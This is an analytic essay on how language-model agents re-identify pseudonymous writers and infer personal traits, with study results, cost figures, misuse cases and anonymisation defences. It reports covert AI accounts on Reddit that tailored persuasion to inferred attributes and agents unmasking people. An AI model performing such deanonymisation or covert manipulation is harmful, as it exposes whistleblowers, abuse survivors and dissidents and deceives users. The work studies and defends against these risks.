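Lermen and colleagues also had an AI agent search the web for the real identities of 338 Hacker News users, working from a summary of each user and with no fixed pool of candidates. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and abstained on nearly all the rest. When it did name someone, it was right 90% of the time.

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 for each person correctly named. These 338 people had also linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had again removed direct identifiers but kept employers, universities, cities and colleagues' names, which a careful pseudonymous writer might never mention.

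The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life (72% precision) and 9 of 36 who asked for career advice (90% precision). Many of the career posts were about generic software work and could have come from thousands of people.

### The scientists who talked to Anthropic

All these people had revealed who they were at some point. The best-known test on people who had not revealed their identities used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts.

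In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews in which a scientist seemed to discuss published work, and had a model with web search look for the publication. She found it for six of them. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which identify the scientist because they have a single author, whereas a paper with five authors would only narrow the search to five people.

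Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. It named 11, but two didn't fit details in the transcripts, so the researchers believe they identified nine.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check these names against a list of participants. Li compared each publication with the interview by hand and rejected one of the model's seven most confident matches, because the work described was probably still under review. A match on methods, results, timeline and team is strong evidence, but a colleague on the same project might match nearly as well. The tests also can't show how many of the other scientists a better search would have found.

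Two later projects searched all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 as re-identifiable, including some where the search led only to a small group, such as a paper's authors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, count 43, or 3.4%. They mostly required the same name to come up in at least three of four runs, which removes lucky guesses but not mistakes that a model makes every time.

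So that they could check the answers, Wen and Li then had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The best agents named the person in 47–48% of the interviews. Without web search, three open models still named 15–28% from memory. The agents with search had the most trouble finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, they answered correctly 91% of the time.

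The gap between 48% and 3.4% is partly due to the models, since Wen and Li used a weaker one on the real interviews. But the invented interviews were also easier, because each drew on web pages the agents could find. Occupation made a large difference too. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are all online and together fit very few people, while dozens of actors share the same film credit.

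### Why real pseudonyms may be harder

People who link their accounts have usually decided they don't need to hide. They may name their employer, describe their projects and give the same facts on both sites, details that a whistleblower would mostly leave out. Removing the link afterwards doesn't remove these details.

The tests were too hard in one respect, though. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) points out that many people use the same nickname or profile picture on several sites, which makes their accounts easy to connect. Lermen and colleagues removed usernames, so their results leave out anyone a simple nickname search would expose.

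They accept that recall would probably be lower for people trying to stay anonymous. But they expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay about the same, and conclude that when the system names someone, it will probably still be right. This doesn't follow, because precision would stay as high only if the agent also made fewer mistakes when it had less information. If it found only 34 of 338 more careful people and still named the wrong person for 25, its precision would be 58%, not 90%. It seems to have made fewer mistakes with the career-advice group, where it abstained 26 times and was wrong once, but that is a very small test.

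Split histories avoid the bias towards people who link their accounts, but both halves come from one account, used for one set of purposes. A person who opens a second account to write about an illness or a bad marriage may never mention there the programming language or football team they discuss on the first. Each half of a Reddit history also contained at least 100 comments, while a throwaway account may have only one. Split histories are a better model of someone who abandons an account and starts again with the same habits.

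### Larger pools and missing matches

In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

$$\text{recall (\%)} \approx 98.35-8.88\,\log_{10}N$$

Here *N* is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The line gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million. Without the reasoning stage, recall would fall to about 12% at a million and to zero at ten million. For the Reddit halves, a similar projection gives about 35% at a million.

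Nobody has tested pools that large, and the trend may not stay straight. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) developed a statistical model for this kind of forecast in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, because identification systems that do well in the laboratory can fail at scale. Who is in the pool also matters. A million random people are easier to rule out than a thousand island doctors, just as Gloire and Mitra found that unrelated researchers were easier to rule out than specialists in the same field.

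A more serious problem is that the target may not be in the pool at all. An employer who searched Reddit for every member of staff would include many who have never used it. Lermen and colleagues express precision in terms of π, the share of targets who have a match:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+\pi W+(1-\pi)F}$$

*R* is the share of targets with a match that the program matches correctly, and *W* is the share of those targets that it matches to the wrong account. *F* is the share of targets *without* a match for whom it names somebody anyway. A program with *R* = 50%, *W* = 3% and *F* = 2% has a precision of 94% if every target has a match, 91% if half do, and 20% if one in a hundred does.

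The program can compensate by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues report that, for the Reddit halves, their system could find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

Their sample is too small to support that claim. They measured *F* on about 5,000 people without a match. With odds of one in 10,000 and a recall of 9%, a single wrong guess among those 5,000 would reduce precision to about 4%. The reported result therefore depends on a confidence threshold at which the system made no wrong guesses. Zero wrong guesses in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. The system is clearly good at abstaining, but it would take millions of unmatched people to show that it is good enough for odds like these.

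### Cost and skill

The clues in Lermen and colleagues' examples support their view that language models threaten pseudonymity mainly by making investigation less work. Anyone with enough time to find both accounts could connect two that praise the same actor in the same rooftop scene.

They report what the agent cost but only estimate that a person would need hours. A more direct comparison appears in 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on research from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR. In one test, $16 of AI use matched the results of a professional investigator who cost nearly $300. The same researchers produced detailed dossiers on about 140 volunteers for around $100 each. Compiling a dossier on a volunteer is a different task from unmasking a pseudonym, but it uses many of the same search skills.

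The person running the search now needs much less skill. Li's matches depended on recognising specialised research from an informal description, which would otherwise take an expert in each field, and the agents that Ko and colleagues tested repeated the Netflix attack without anyone designing a scoring formula. Language models can also make searches possible that are too large for a person to do. No investigator, however good at spotting clues, could read the histories of 89,000 Hacker News users to find one person.

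Running the search agent on a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, at $1 to $4 per account. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a government or a large company could. If the agent made errors as often as it did on Hacker News, it would name the wrong person for about 74,000 of those accounts.

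## When an inference is accurate enough to do harm

A search that wrongly names 74,000 people can still be worthwhile to the searcher, because most of the harm from a wrong guess falls on the person named. The harm from guesses of a given accuracy therefore depends on how rare the guessed trait is and on what someone does with the answer.

### Rare traits

Suppose a program reads the posts of 10,000 forum members, 2% of whom have a certain illness, and guesses who has it. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it doesn't flag, is also 80%.

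| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,960 | 2,120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 7,840 | 7,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The program is right about 80% of the members, but only 160 of the 2,120 people it flags (about 7.5%) are ill. The other 1,960 are a fifth of the healthy members, and they outnumber the ill people it flags because the healthy group is so much larger.

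The same calculation works for any trait if we write it in odds. With π for the share of people who have the trait,

$$\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{no trait}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The last fraction is 0.8/0.2 here, so a flag multiplies the odds by four. If the trait is being a woman, and half the members are women, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the program is right about 80% of the members it flags. For the illness, the odds go from 2:98 to 8:98, and it is right about only 7.5% of them. If the program still found 160 of the ill members, it could wrongly flag only about 18 healthy members, instead of 1,960, for about 90% of its flags to be correct.

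### Who pays for the mistakes

A precision of 7.5% is good enough for an advertiser. Suppose showing someone an advert for a treatment costs 1 cent, and each ill person who sees it brings in 30 cents on average. Showing it to everyone brings in 0.6 cents per person, which is less than the cost. Showing it only to the flagged members brings in about 2.3 cents per person, more than twice the cost. The healthy people who see it lose almost nothing.

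In general, it pays to act on a guess when

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

where *p* is the probability that the guess is right, *B* is the gain from acting on a right guess and *C* is the loss from acting on a wrong one. For the advertiser, *B* is 29 cents and *C* is 1 cent, so the threshold is about 3%.

The formula counts only the gains and losses of the person who acts. An employer who dismissed everyone on the list would dismiss about twelve healthy people for each ill one, and would seriously wrong the ill people too. But if the people dismissed can't find out why, the employer's *C* may be close to zero. A government that wants to frighten its critics may gain from some of its mistakes, because people who see that the innocent are punished too have more reason to keep quiet. We shouldn't expect low precision to restrain such an employer or government.

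### Acting only on confident guesses

Someone who does care about mistakes can discard the doubtful guesses. Suppose a stricter version of the illness program flags only 10% of the ill members and 0.05% of the healthy ones. It finds 20 ill people and wrongly flags about five healthy ones, so about 80% of the people it flags are ill. It also misses 180 of the 200 ill members, which makes it useless for a medical survey but good enough for a blackmailer, who needs only a few victims.

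Average accuracy is a poor guide to the danger. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2's confident answers were right far more often than its answers as a whole. An attacker couldn't count on the same precision with texts by people the model had never come across, because fewer of its answers would be right to begin with.

An attacker can also use a weak guess to decide whom to look at more closely. The original program narrows 10,000 members to 2,120, and someone with access to medical or pharmacy records could then check those 2,120. Most of the people wrongly flagged would only have their records searched, which is still a harm, though a smaller one than dismissal.

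### Kinds of harm

| Harm | Does the guess have to be right? | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of a name or a secret | Yes | Whistleblowers, abuse survivors, peer reviewers |
| Discrimination over an inferred trait | No | People who have a stigmatised trait, or write as if they do |
| Manipulation through tailored messages | Only more often than chance | Anyone with a long posting history |
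| Impersonation | The imitator already has a target | Activists and well-known writers |
| False accusation | No, the harm comes from its being wrong | People on a short list of suspects, and writers whose style is easy to mistake |
| Self-censorship | No, the fear of being identified is enough | Dissidents, and anyone with an unpopular opinion |

The amount of information that puts a writer at risk varies from person to person. An abuse survivor may be in danger as soon as her former partner learns which town she lives in, even if nobody connects her name to her posts. A whistleblower's employer often already knows that only a few dozen people could have seen the leaked document, so even a modest clue from style can narrow the list considerably. Peer reviewers usually face less danger than either, but Desai and colleagues point out that authors could retaliate against reviewers who rejected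 their papers.

An inference can harm people even if they never disclosed anything they considered private. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, explains this with Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on context. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed to tell an employer. A forum member who complains about an intersection has agreed to discuss traffic, but presumably not to let anyone with a chatbot work out their home city.

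### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

In the clearest documented case of someone using inferred attributes on people without their consent, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 of the awards that users give for changing their minds. One of three versions of the AI tailored its arguments to the user's age, gender, politics and other attributes, which a model had inferred from the user's posting history.

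The tailored version was the most persuasive of the three. But the 137 awards cover all the versions, so they don't show how much the personal details added. Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), and the researchers abandoned it after the backlash. The moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers disclosed it, which a marketer or a propagandist wouldn't have had to do.

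State surveillance is the most serious case, and the evidence is harder to interpret. IT Brew (2025) summarised an OpenAI report about users who asked ChatGPT to help design tools for large-scale social media monitoring. One was apparently working for a government client. OpenAI found that these users had not used its models to do the monitoring itself.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) goes much further. It describes an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had ChatGPT polish status reports on a campaign against dissidents. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and the use of AI for monitoring and profiling. They also described:

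- a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents
- false accusations that officers might make to a suspect's employer or landlord
- fake accounts in the names of leading dissidents
- the arrest and interrogation of a young woman on suspicion of posting one pro-Taiwan tweet
- critics who posted less, or gave up entirely, after the harassment

OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, and an official writing to superiors has reasons to exaggerate, but the evidence supports some of it. Investigators had already found a website with the same unusual name, and they found five Bluesky accounts impersonating one dissident, all created on the same day. Nothing in OpenAI's account, however, shows a model working out who wrote a text. The woman's arrest shows what can happen when the police connect a person to a post, but not how they made the connection.

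There appears to be no public record from these two years of anyone using a language model to identify an anonymous writer by style and then harming them. This offers limited reassurance, because a victim who loses a job rarely learns how the employer found out, and only the model's provider can see what the employer typed. OpenAI learned of the Chinese campaign because one user asked for help with its paperwork. According to that user's reports, the campaign mainly used models running on its own computers, where no provider could monitor their use.

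False accusations are easier to document, at least for the related question of whether a person or an AI wrote something. Desai and colleagues recount a case from May 2026 in which a Commonwealth Short Story Prize entrant was accused of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, responded by consulting Claude, and readers mocked it for that. The accusation of misconduct failed, and the story won the overall prize. Karnaukh's *Your Text Looks Like from GPT* studies online accounts by academics who wrote their own texts but had colleagues or software attribute them to a machine. Careful, conventional academic prose seems especially likely to attract this suspicion.

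Models have since become much better at this task. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written in the main test by Desai and colleagues. It also flagged 0.5% of newer news articles that a specialised detector had classified as human-written, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. In a contest with 10,000 honest entrants, the first rate would produce about one false accusation and the second about fifty.

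### Demonstrations

Most of the cases that made the news were demonstrations in which people tested a model on their own writing. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* noted that Piper was far from the only person whose unpublished work a chatbot had recognised, but called the results "anecdata". The tests by Desai and colleagues have since provided systematic evidence.

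In mid-2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, announced that he would "cannibalize a piece of my own anonymity to do an experiment". He revealed that he had written a published document of medium importance to Ethereum at some point this decade. The coverage in DigitalToday, a Korean technology publication, gives neither a method nor a result, so the experiment is not yet evidence for or against language models' ability to infer who wrote a text.

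A success would also be hard to interpret. Someone unmasking a pseudonym has a document and needs its author, but Buterin named himself as the author and challenged people to find the document. They only have to search writing about one subject from one decade, and they can compare it with a great deal of his signed writing. A failure would be more informative, since few authors' writing should be easier to identify.

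### Legitimate uses

Historians and literary scholars use the same methods on disputed works, usually without putting anyone at risk. Courts and police may need them to investigate threats or forged messages. In those cases, the base rate matters as much as it does for illness. Suppose the style of a ransom note is 1,000 times as likely if the suspect wrote it as if someone else did. If the only other possible writer is the suspect's brother, and the two are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the suspect wrote it is 99.9%. If the police found the suspect by searching the blogs of 100,000 people for the closest match, and have no other evidence, the probability is about 1%.

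Linking accounts also helps to expose fake ones. OpenAI's investigators connected two campaigns through a single X account that had posted insults aimed at a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group and, months later, an unusual hashtag attacking a Japanese politician. They used hashtags, images and dates. A model that compares writing could extend such work to accounts that share none of those, but it could just as well link two accounts that belong to the dissident.

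Another reason fairness audits need inferred attributes is that a company checking whether its chatbot gives women worse answers may not know which users are women. An auditor can use guesses, as long as nobody acts on them individually, but wrong guesses will make the gap look smaller. Suppose half the users are women, the guesses are 80% accurate for both sexes, and the chatbot answers men correctly 90% of the time and women 80%. The group labelled "men" then gets correct answers 88% of the time and the group labelled "women" 82%, so a ten-point gap looks like a six-point one. The auditor can correct for this if the error rate is known and the errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers. The second condition may fail because stereotypes can affect both the guesses and the answers.

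### Are most people safe in practice?

A sceptic could accept all the test results and still argue that the danger is small because most people who write under a pseudonym have published little and have no enemies who would bother to look for them.

The evidence supports the first half of this for naming an author from memory. In the Reddit test, users with more than 200 recent posts and comments in a forum wrote 31% of the texts but accounted for about 60% of Fable 5.2's correct answers. Careful editing can help too. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, though they did well on Wikipedia text.

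People who have published little are still exposed to attribute inference, which needs only their pseudonymous posts. Publishing little also protects them less against an attacker who knows them. An abuser, for example, has years of messages from his former partner and knows her job, her family and her turns of phrase. He might recognise her posts without a model if he came across them, but a model could help him search a whole forum for them.

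The second half of the argument is probably true of most people as well, but people who have enemies may not resemble everyone else. Suppose that 1,000 of a million pseudonymous writers each have a determined enemy. From a single long comment, Fable 5.2 could recognise about 130 of those 1,000 if they are like the Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts, and about 690 if they are like the users with more than 500. Journalists, activists and outspoken researchers often make their enemies by publishing, so many of them will be closer to the second group. In either case more than 99.9% of the million come to no harm, so the sceptic can be right about the typical writer even though the danger to certain people is severe.

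Attackers may also have no grudge against anyone in particular. Lermen and colleagues suggest that companies could connect forum posts to customer profiles for advertising, and that criminals could build profiles for scams. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents collected public information about people and wrote phishing emails, which got clicks about as often as emails by human experts. A search costs a few dollars or less per person, so an attacker can profit even from targets worth only slightly more than that.

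Even someone who never writes anonymously is at risk. If a model is asked which member of staff wrote a hostile review, it may wrongly name the colleague who has a well-known blog.

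## Rewriting text to hide its author

A writer who fears being identified can start by deleting names, places, dates and numbers from a text before posting it. Commercial anonymisers do this automatically. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) ran Microsoft's tool on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the users' attributes fell only from 86.7% to 66.3%.

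One of their examples shows why. Someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. A tool that deletes only one of these statements scores about 50% on the usual measure of anonymisation, which is the share of revealing words the tool caught. But the other statement still reveals the person's age, since anyone can look up when the iPhone came out. Other clues, like the "hook turn" that pointed to Melbourne, contain no name or number to delete.

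### Editing by hand

In 2012 Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt found that volunteers with no training could defeat the stylometry programs of the time just by trying to write differently. Translating a text into another language and back was less satisfactory, partly because the writer can't control what changes. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) credits the three researchers with pointing out this drawback.

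Changing a text's style does not remove the facts in it, however. Wang and colleagues told their 240 participants which attribute a model could infer from each comment and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given much the same instructions, succeeded on half of the 32 comments. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details, found something to change in 25 of them. It prevented the inference in six comments when it replaced details with placeholders and in three when it replaced them with more general terms.

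The rewrites that worked removed the clue itself. In one comment, the writer said that doing an MBA had "felt right". One participant hid the exact qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree", but another deleted only "career-wise", which left the qualification visible. In a comment about the ghost of the Residenz in Munich, ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and a model could still name the city. A participant did better by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man.

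The researchers sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy, and some used more than one:

| Strategy | Rewrites | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the text but keeping the facts | 74 | 36% |
| Deleting the clue | 41 | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% |
| Making the statement ambiguous | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

The researchers aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so the percentages are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each one works. The most popular strategy was clearly the least effective. Participants had an advantage over ordinary writers, who have to notice that a comment reveals something before they can fix it.

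### Paraphrasing with a language model

A language model can change a text's style much faster than its author can. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rewriting on posts by ten bloggers and reviews by nine prolific Google reviewers. A small Llama model described the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in five samples of each person's writing, then rewrote their other texts to suppress those habits while keeping the meaning. The table gives F1 scores for a classifier trained on the original texts to recognise who wrote them.

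| Version of the text | Bloggers | Reviewers | Similarity to the original (blogs / reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.77 | 1 / 1 |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Rewritten in a neutral style | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
| Rewritten using the description | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

Rewriting with the description cut the classifier's score by 61% for bloggers and 73% for reviewers. But telling the model to write neutrally worked about as well, so analysing the writer's style may be unnecessary.

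Much of the protection seems to come from changing the text more. When Khan and colleagues used a different model, MiniCPM, the rewrites stayed closer to the originals, with similarities of 0.82 and 0.89, but the classifier still scored almost 0.5 on both sets. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.7 can also change the meaning substantially. In one example, an article on "human stupidity" became one about "human behavior patterns", which removed the blogger's opinion along with the style.

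Zhang and Zhang had their agent explain which features of an article had revealed the journalist who wrote it, and then had a model rewrite the article to change those features.

| | One target author (F1) | No target, author in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.561 | 1.2% |

They describe the guided result as nearly random for one target and say the meaning stayed largely the same, though they give no similarity scores. However, the agent that judged the rewrites had also suggested the changes. An attacker who measured other features, such as function words or character sequences, might do better.

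### Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy is meant to provide protection that doesn't depend on who the attacker is. The idea is to add enough randomness to the rewriting that nobody can tell much about the original from the result. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, use this definition:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in V]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in V]$$

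Here *M* is the random rewriting procedure, *D* and *D′* are any two original texts, and *V* is any set of possible rewrites. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much a rewrite can reveal. With ε = 0.1, any given rewrite is at most 1.1 times as likely to come from one original as from another, so an attacker learns very little from it. With ε = 10, it can be 22,000 times as likely.

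A language model already has the randomness this requires. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and it picks one at random with a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where *u* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. As *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) explains, an ordinary model becomes differentially private if the user sets the temperature and limits the range of the scores. If all scores lie between $b_1$ and $b_2$, Utpala and colleagues prove that a paraphrase of *n* tokens has a budget of

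$$\varepsilon=\frac{2n(b_2-b_1)}{T}$$

provided that the model was not trained on the kind of private documents it is rewriting.

The total privacy budget grows with *n*, the number of tokens. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) used scores between 0 and 1 and temperatures up to 1.75. At the highest temperature, the budget is 2/1.75, or about 1.14, per token. For a comment of 100 tokens, the total is 114, which allows one original to be more than 10⁴⁹ times as likely as another. Odds of about 8 billion to one are enough to single out one person on Earth, so this guarantee doesn't rule out identifying the author. Reducing the total to 1 would take a temperature of 200. The model would then be only 0.5% more likely to choose its best token than its worst, so the comment would be a random string of words.

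The formula describes the worst case, and real rewrites may reveal much less, so researchers also test rewrites against actual attackers. Khan and colleagues found that a budget of 25 reduced the classifier's score on the ten bloggers to 0.07, no better than guessing. But it also raised the text's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, from 41 to about 8,770, so the text was close to gibberish. With a budget of 100, the classifier's score fell only slightly, from 0.66 on the originals to 0.58, and the perplexity was still 928.

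Older methods add the noise to one word at a time, which causes different problems, such as changes in meaning. In an example from Utpala and colleagues, one such method turned a tuna appetizer in a restaurant review into a tuna dessert.

### One model guesses, another edits

Staab and colleagues propose adversarial anonymisation, which has no such guarantee but produces readable text. The user chooses which attributes to hide. One model guesses them from the text and gives its reasoning, and another edits the text to remove the clues. The first model then guesses again from the edited version alone. The process stops when the first model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

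The invented guesses and edits below show how the process might go for the first sentence of the ferry comment if the doctor wants to hide his occupation and location.

| Round | Text that the first model sees | Its guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ferry's off again, third day running, so I covered the late clinic on my own. | Health worker, from "clinic". Small island, from "ferry". |
| 2 | Transport's off again, third day running, so I covered the late shift on my own. | Possibly a nurse, from "covered the late shift". Britain, from "third day running". |
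| 3 | No transport again, for the third day, so I had to work late alone. | None |

The final version hides both attributes but leaves out the point of the comment, that the ferry isn't running. If the doctor put that back, the comment would reveal the island again.

On the Reddit comments, with GPT-4 as both attacker and editor, three rounds reduced the attacker's accuracy to 45.3%, and five rounds reduced it to 41.6%. Showing the editor the attacker's guesses made a big difference, since two rounds with the guesses protected the text better and kept it closer to the original than five rounds without them.

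The method was much better at hiding precise facts than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% with the Microsoft tool, but it still named the right country 46% of the time. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. If someone discusses which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will probably guess that the writer is a woman, even after the editor has removed every mention of their sex.

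Fifty people rated a sample of anonymised texts, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Readability | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tool | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| One round | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Two rounds | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Three rounds | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The text stayed readable but lost more of its meaning with each round. With GPT-4, each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. Using a company's model means sending the company the unedited draft, which may be unacceptable to a whistleblower. Llama 3.1 70B did almost as well as GPT-4, and someone with powerful enough hardware can run it privately.

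### Why content survives a change of style

These defences were mostly tested against small classifiers or models from 2023 to 2025. Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against models that can name an author from a single text. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the style less identifiable while keeping the content. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name each text's author. The table gives the average accuracy for the two rewrites.

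| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Journal reviews (about 700) | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting removed more than 60% of the correct answers on private reviews, but only about 10% of Opus 5.5's correct answers on papers. Authors the model knew well remained easy to name. Of the 34 stories by the authors it knew best, Opus 5.5 attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

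To see why, we can split the evidence for one author *a* over another author *b* into the content *c* and the style *s*:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid c,s)}{P(b\mid c,s)}=\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}+\log\frac{P(c\mid a)}{P(c\mid b)}+\log\frac{P(s\mid c,a)}{P(s\mid c,b)}$$

Disguising the style perfectly reduces the last term to zero but does not change the others. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, one of whom is the island's doctor, and each is initially equally likely to have written a comment about ferry subsidies and a late clinic. The comment's content is 500 times as likely if the doctor wrote it as if any other member did, and its style is 20 times as likely. Together, the content and style make it about 91% likely that he wrote it. With the style disguised, this falls to 33%, but he is still far more likely than any other member to be the author.

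A rewrite that keeps a text's meaning can't do much to hide the author when a model can identify them from that meaning. A research paper contains its author's own idea, and a story contains its author's plot and themes. A review is mostly about someone else's work, so its style may do more to identify the reviewer. This would explain the large drop in identification for private reviews, but the drop for journal reviews was much smaller. All the private reviews came from six people, so the habits of one or two of them could have greatly affected the result.

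### When AI makes everyone write alike

Many people already have AI polish their writing without meaning to hide anything. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how this affects the variety of people's writing. They had three models improve Reddit stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT, using ordinary requests such as to rephrase a text or correct its grammar. Where the effect was statistically significant, variance in the writing's complexity fell by 21–50%. Variance also fell in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts published after ChatGPT's release, although other changes over the same period may have contributed.

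More uniform writing should make authors harder to tell apart. The researchers trained classifiers to infer personal traits from people's original texts, then ran them on AI-polished versions. These are F1 scores:

| Trait | Random guessing | Original | Polished by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Political party | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Personality | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Age group | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

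Polishing removed most of the classifiers' advantage over guessing when they predicted age, but only about a third of it when they predicted gender. It also skewed their mistakes, so they more often labelled writers as older, male and Democratic. A young Republican woman might be safer from someone looking for people like her, but anyone who uses such predictions to count or select people will get distorted results.

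Sourati and colleagues also point out that polishing may erase the changes in people's language that clinicians and researchers use to detect depression and suicidal thoughts. It may also erase dialect and other traces of where people come from. The classifiers rated the polished texts as less empathetic too, which matters if the writer is trying to comfort someone.

Rewriting a text with AI also hides its author better when many other people do the same. If only one member of a forum polishes their comments with AI, the polish becomes a distinctive habit that is easy to spot. In another test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly detected AI prose in 81% of texts where a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. A reviewer who disguises a report with AI may stay anonymous but be accused of having a chatbot write it.

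### Stronger attackers and older posts

Most of the tests above use an attacker who has seen only text that hasn't been rewritten. A more determined attacker can run the suspects' known texts through the same rewriting tool and learn what each person's writing looks like afterwards. Utpala and colleagues tried both kinds of attacker on reviews by ten authors that ChatGPT had paraphrased at a high temperature. Khan and colleagues did the same with their Google reviewers.

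| Texts | Original (F1) | Rewritten, attacker trained on originals | Rewritten, attacker trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.99 | about 0.45 | about 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.97 | about 0.25 | about 0.73 |
| Google reviews | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

For the film reviews, the defence seemed to remove more than half of the attacker's success, but the attacker regained nearly all of that loss after adapting. The paraphrases evidently still differed from author to author, in ways that a classifier trained on the originals had not learned to use. The style-guided rewrites gave better protection, though the attacker's score of 0.35 was still well above chance for nine people. Sourati and colleagues' classifiers had never seen polished text, so their study also tests the weaker kind of attacker, which has not adapted to the defence.

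A similar problem affects adversarial anonymisation. The editing model removes only the clues that the guessing model finds, and GPT-4 was both the guesser and the final attacker in the main test. A better model might notice a clue that GPT-4 missed in every round. Staab and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method offers no guarantee against an attacker with background knowledge. For example, the doctor's former partner might recognise him in "I had to work late alone" because she remembers the week the ferries stopped.

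Any one attacker's accuracy on rewritten text is only a lower limit on how accurate attackers can be. Desai and colleagues, for example, did not run Fable 5.2, their best model at naming authors, on the rewrites.

An attacker can also save a comment today and try again to identify its author with each new model. Once the comment is posted, the writer can't disguise the text any better in copies that other people have kept. Someone whose safety depends on a comment staying anonymous for ten years therefore needs a disguise that will work against models that don't exist yet.

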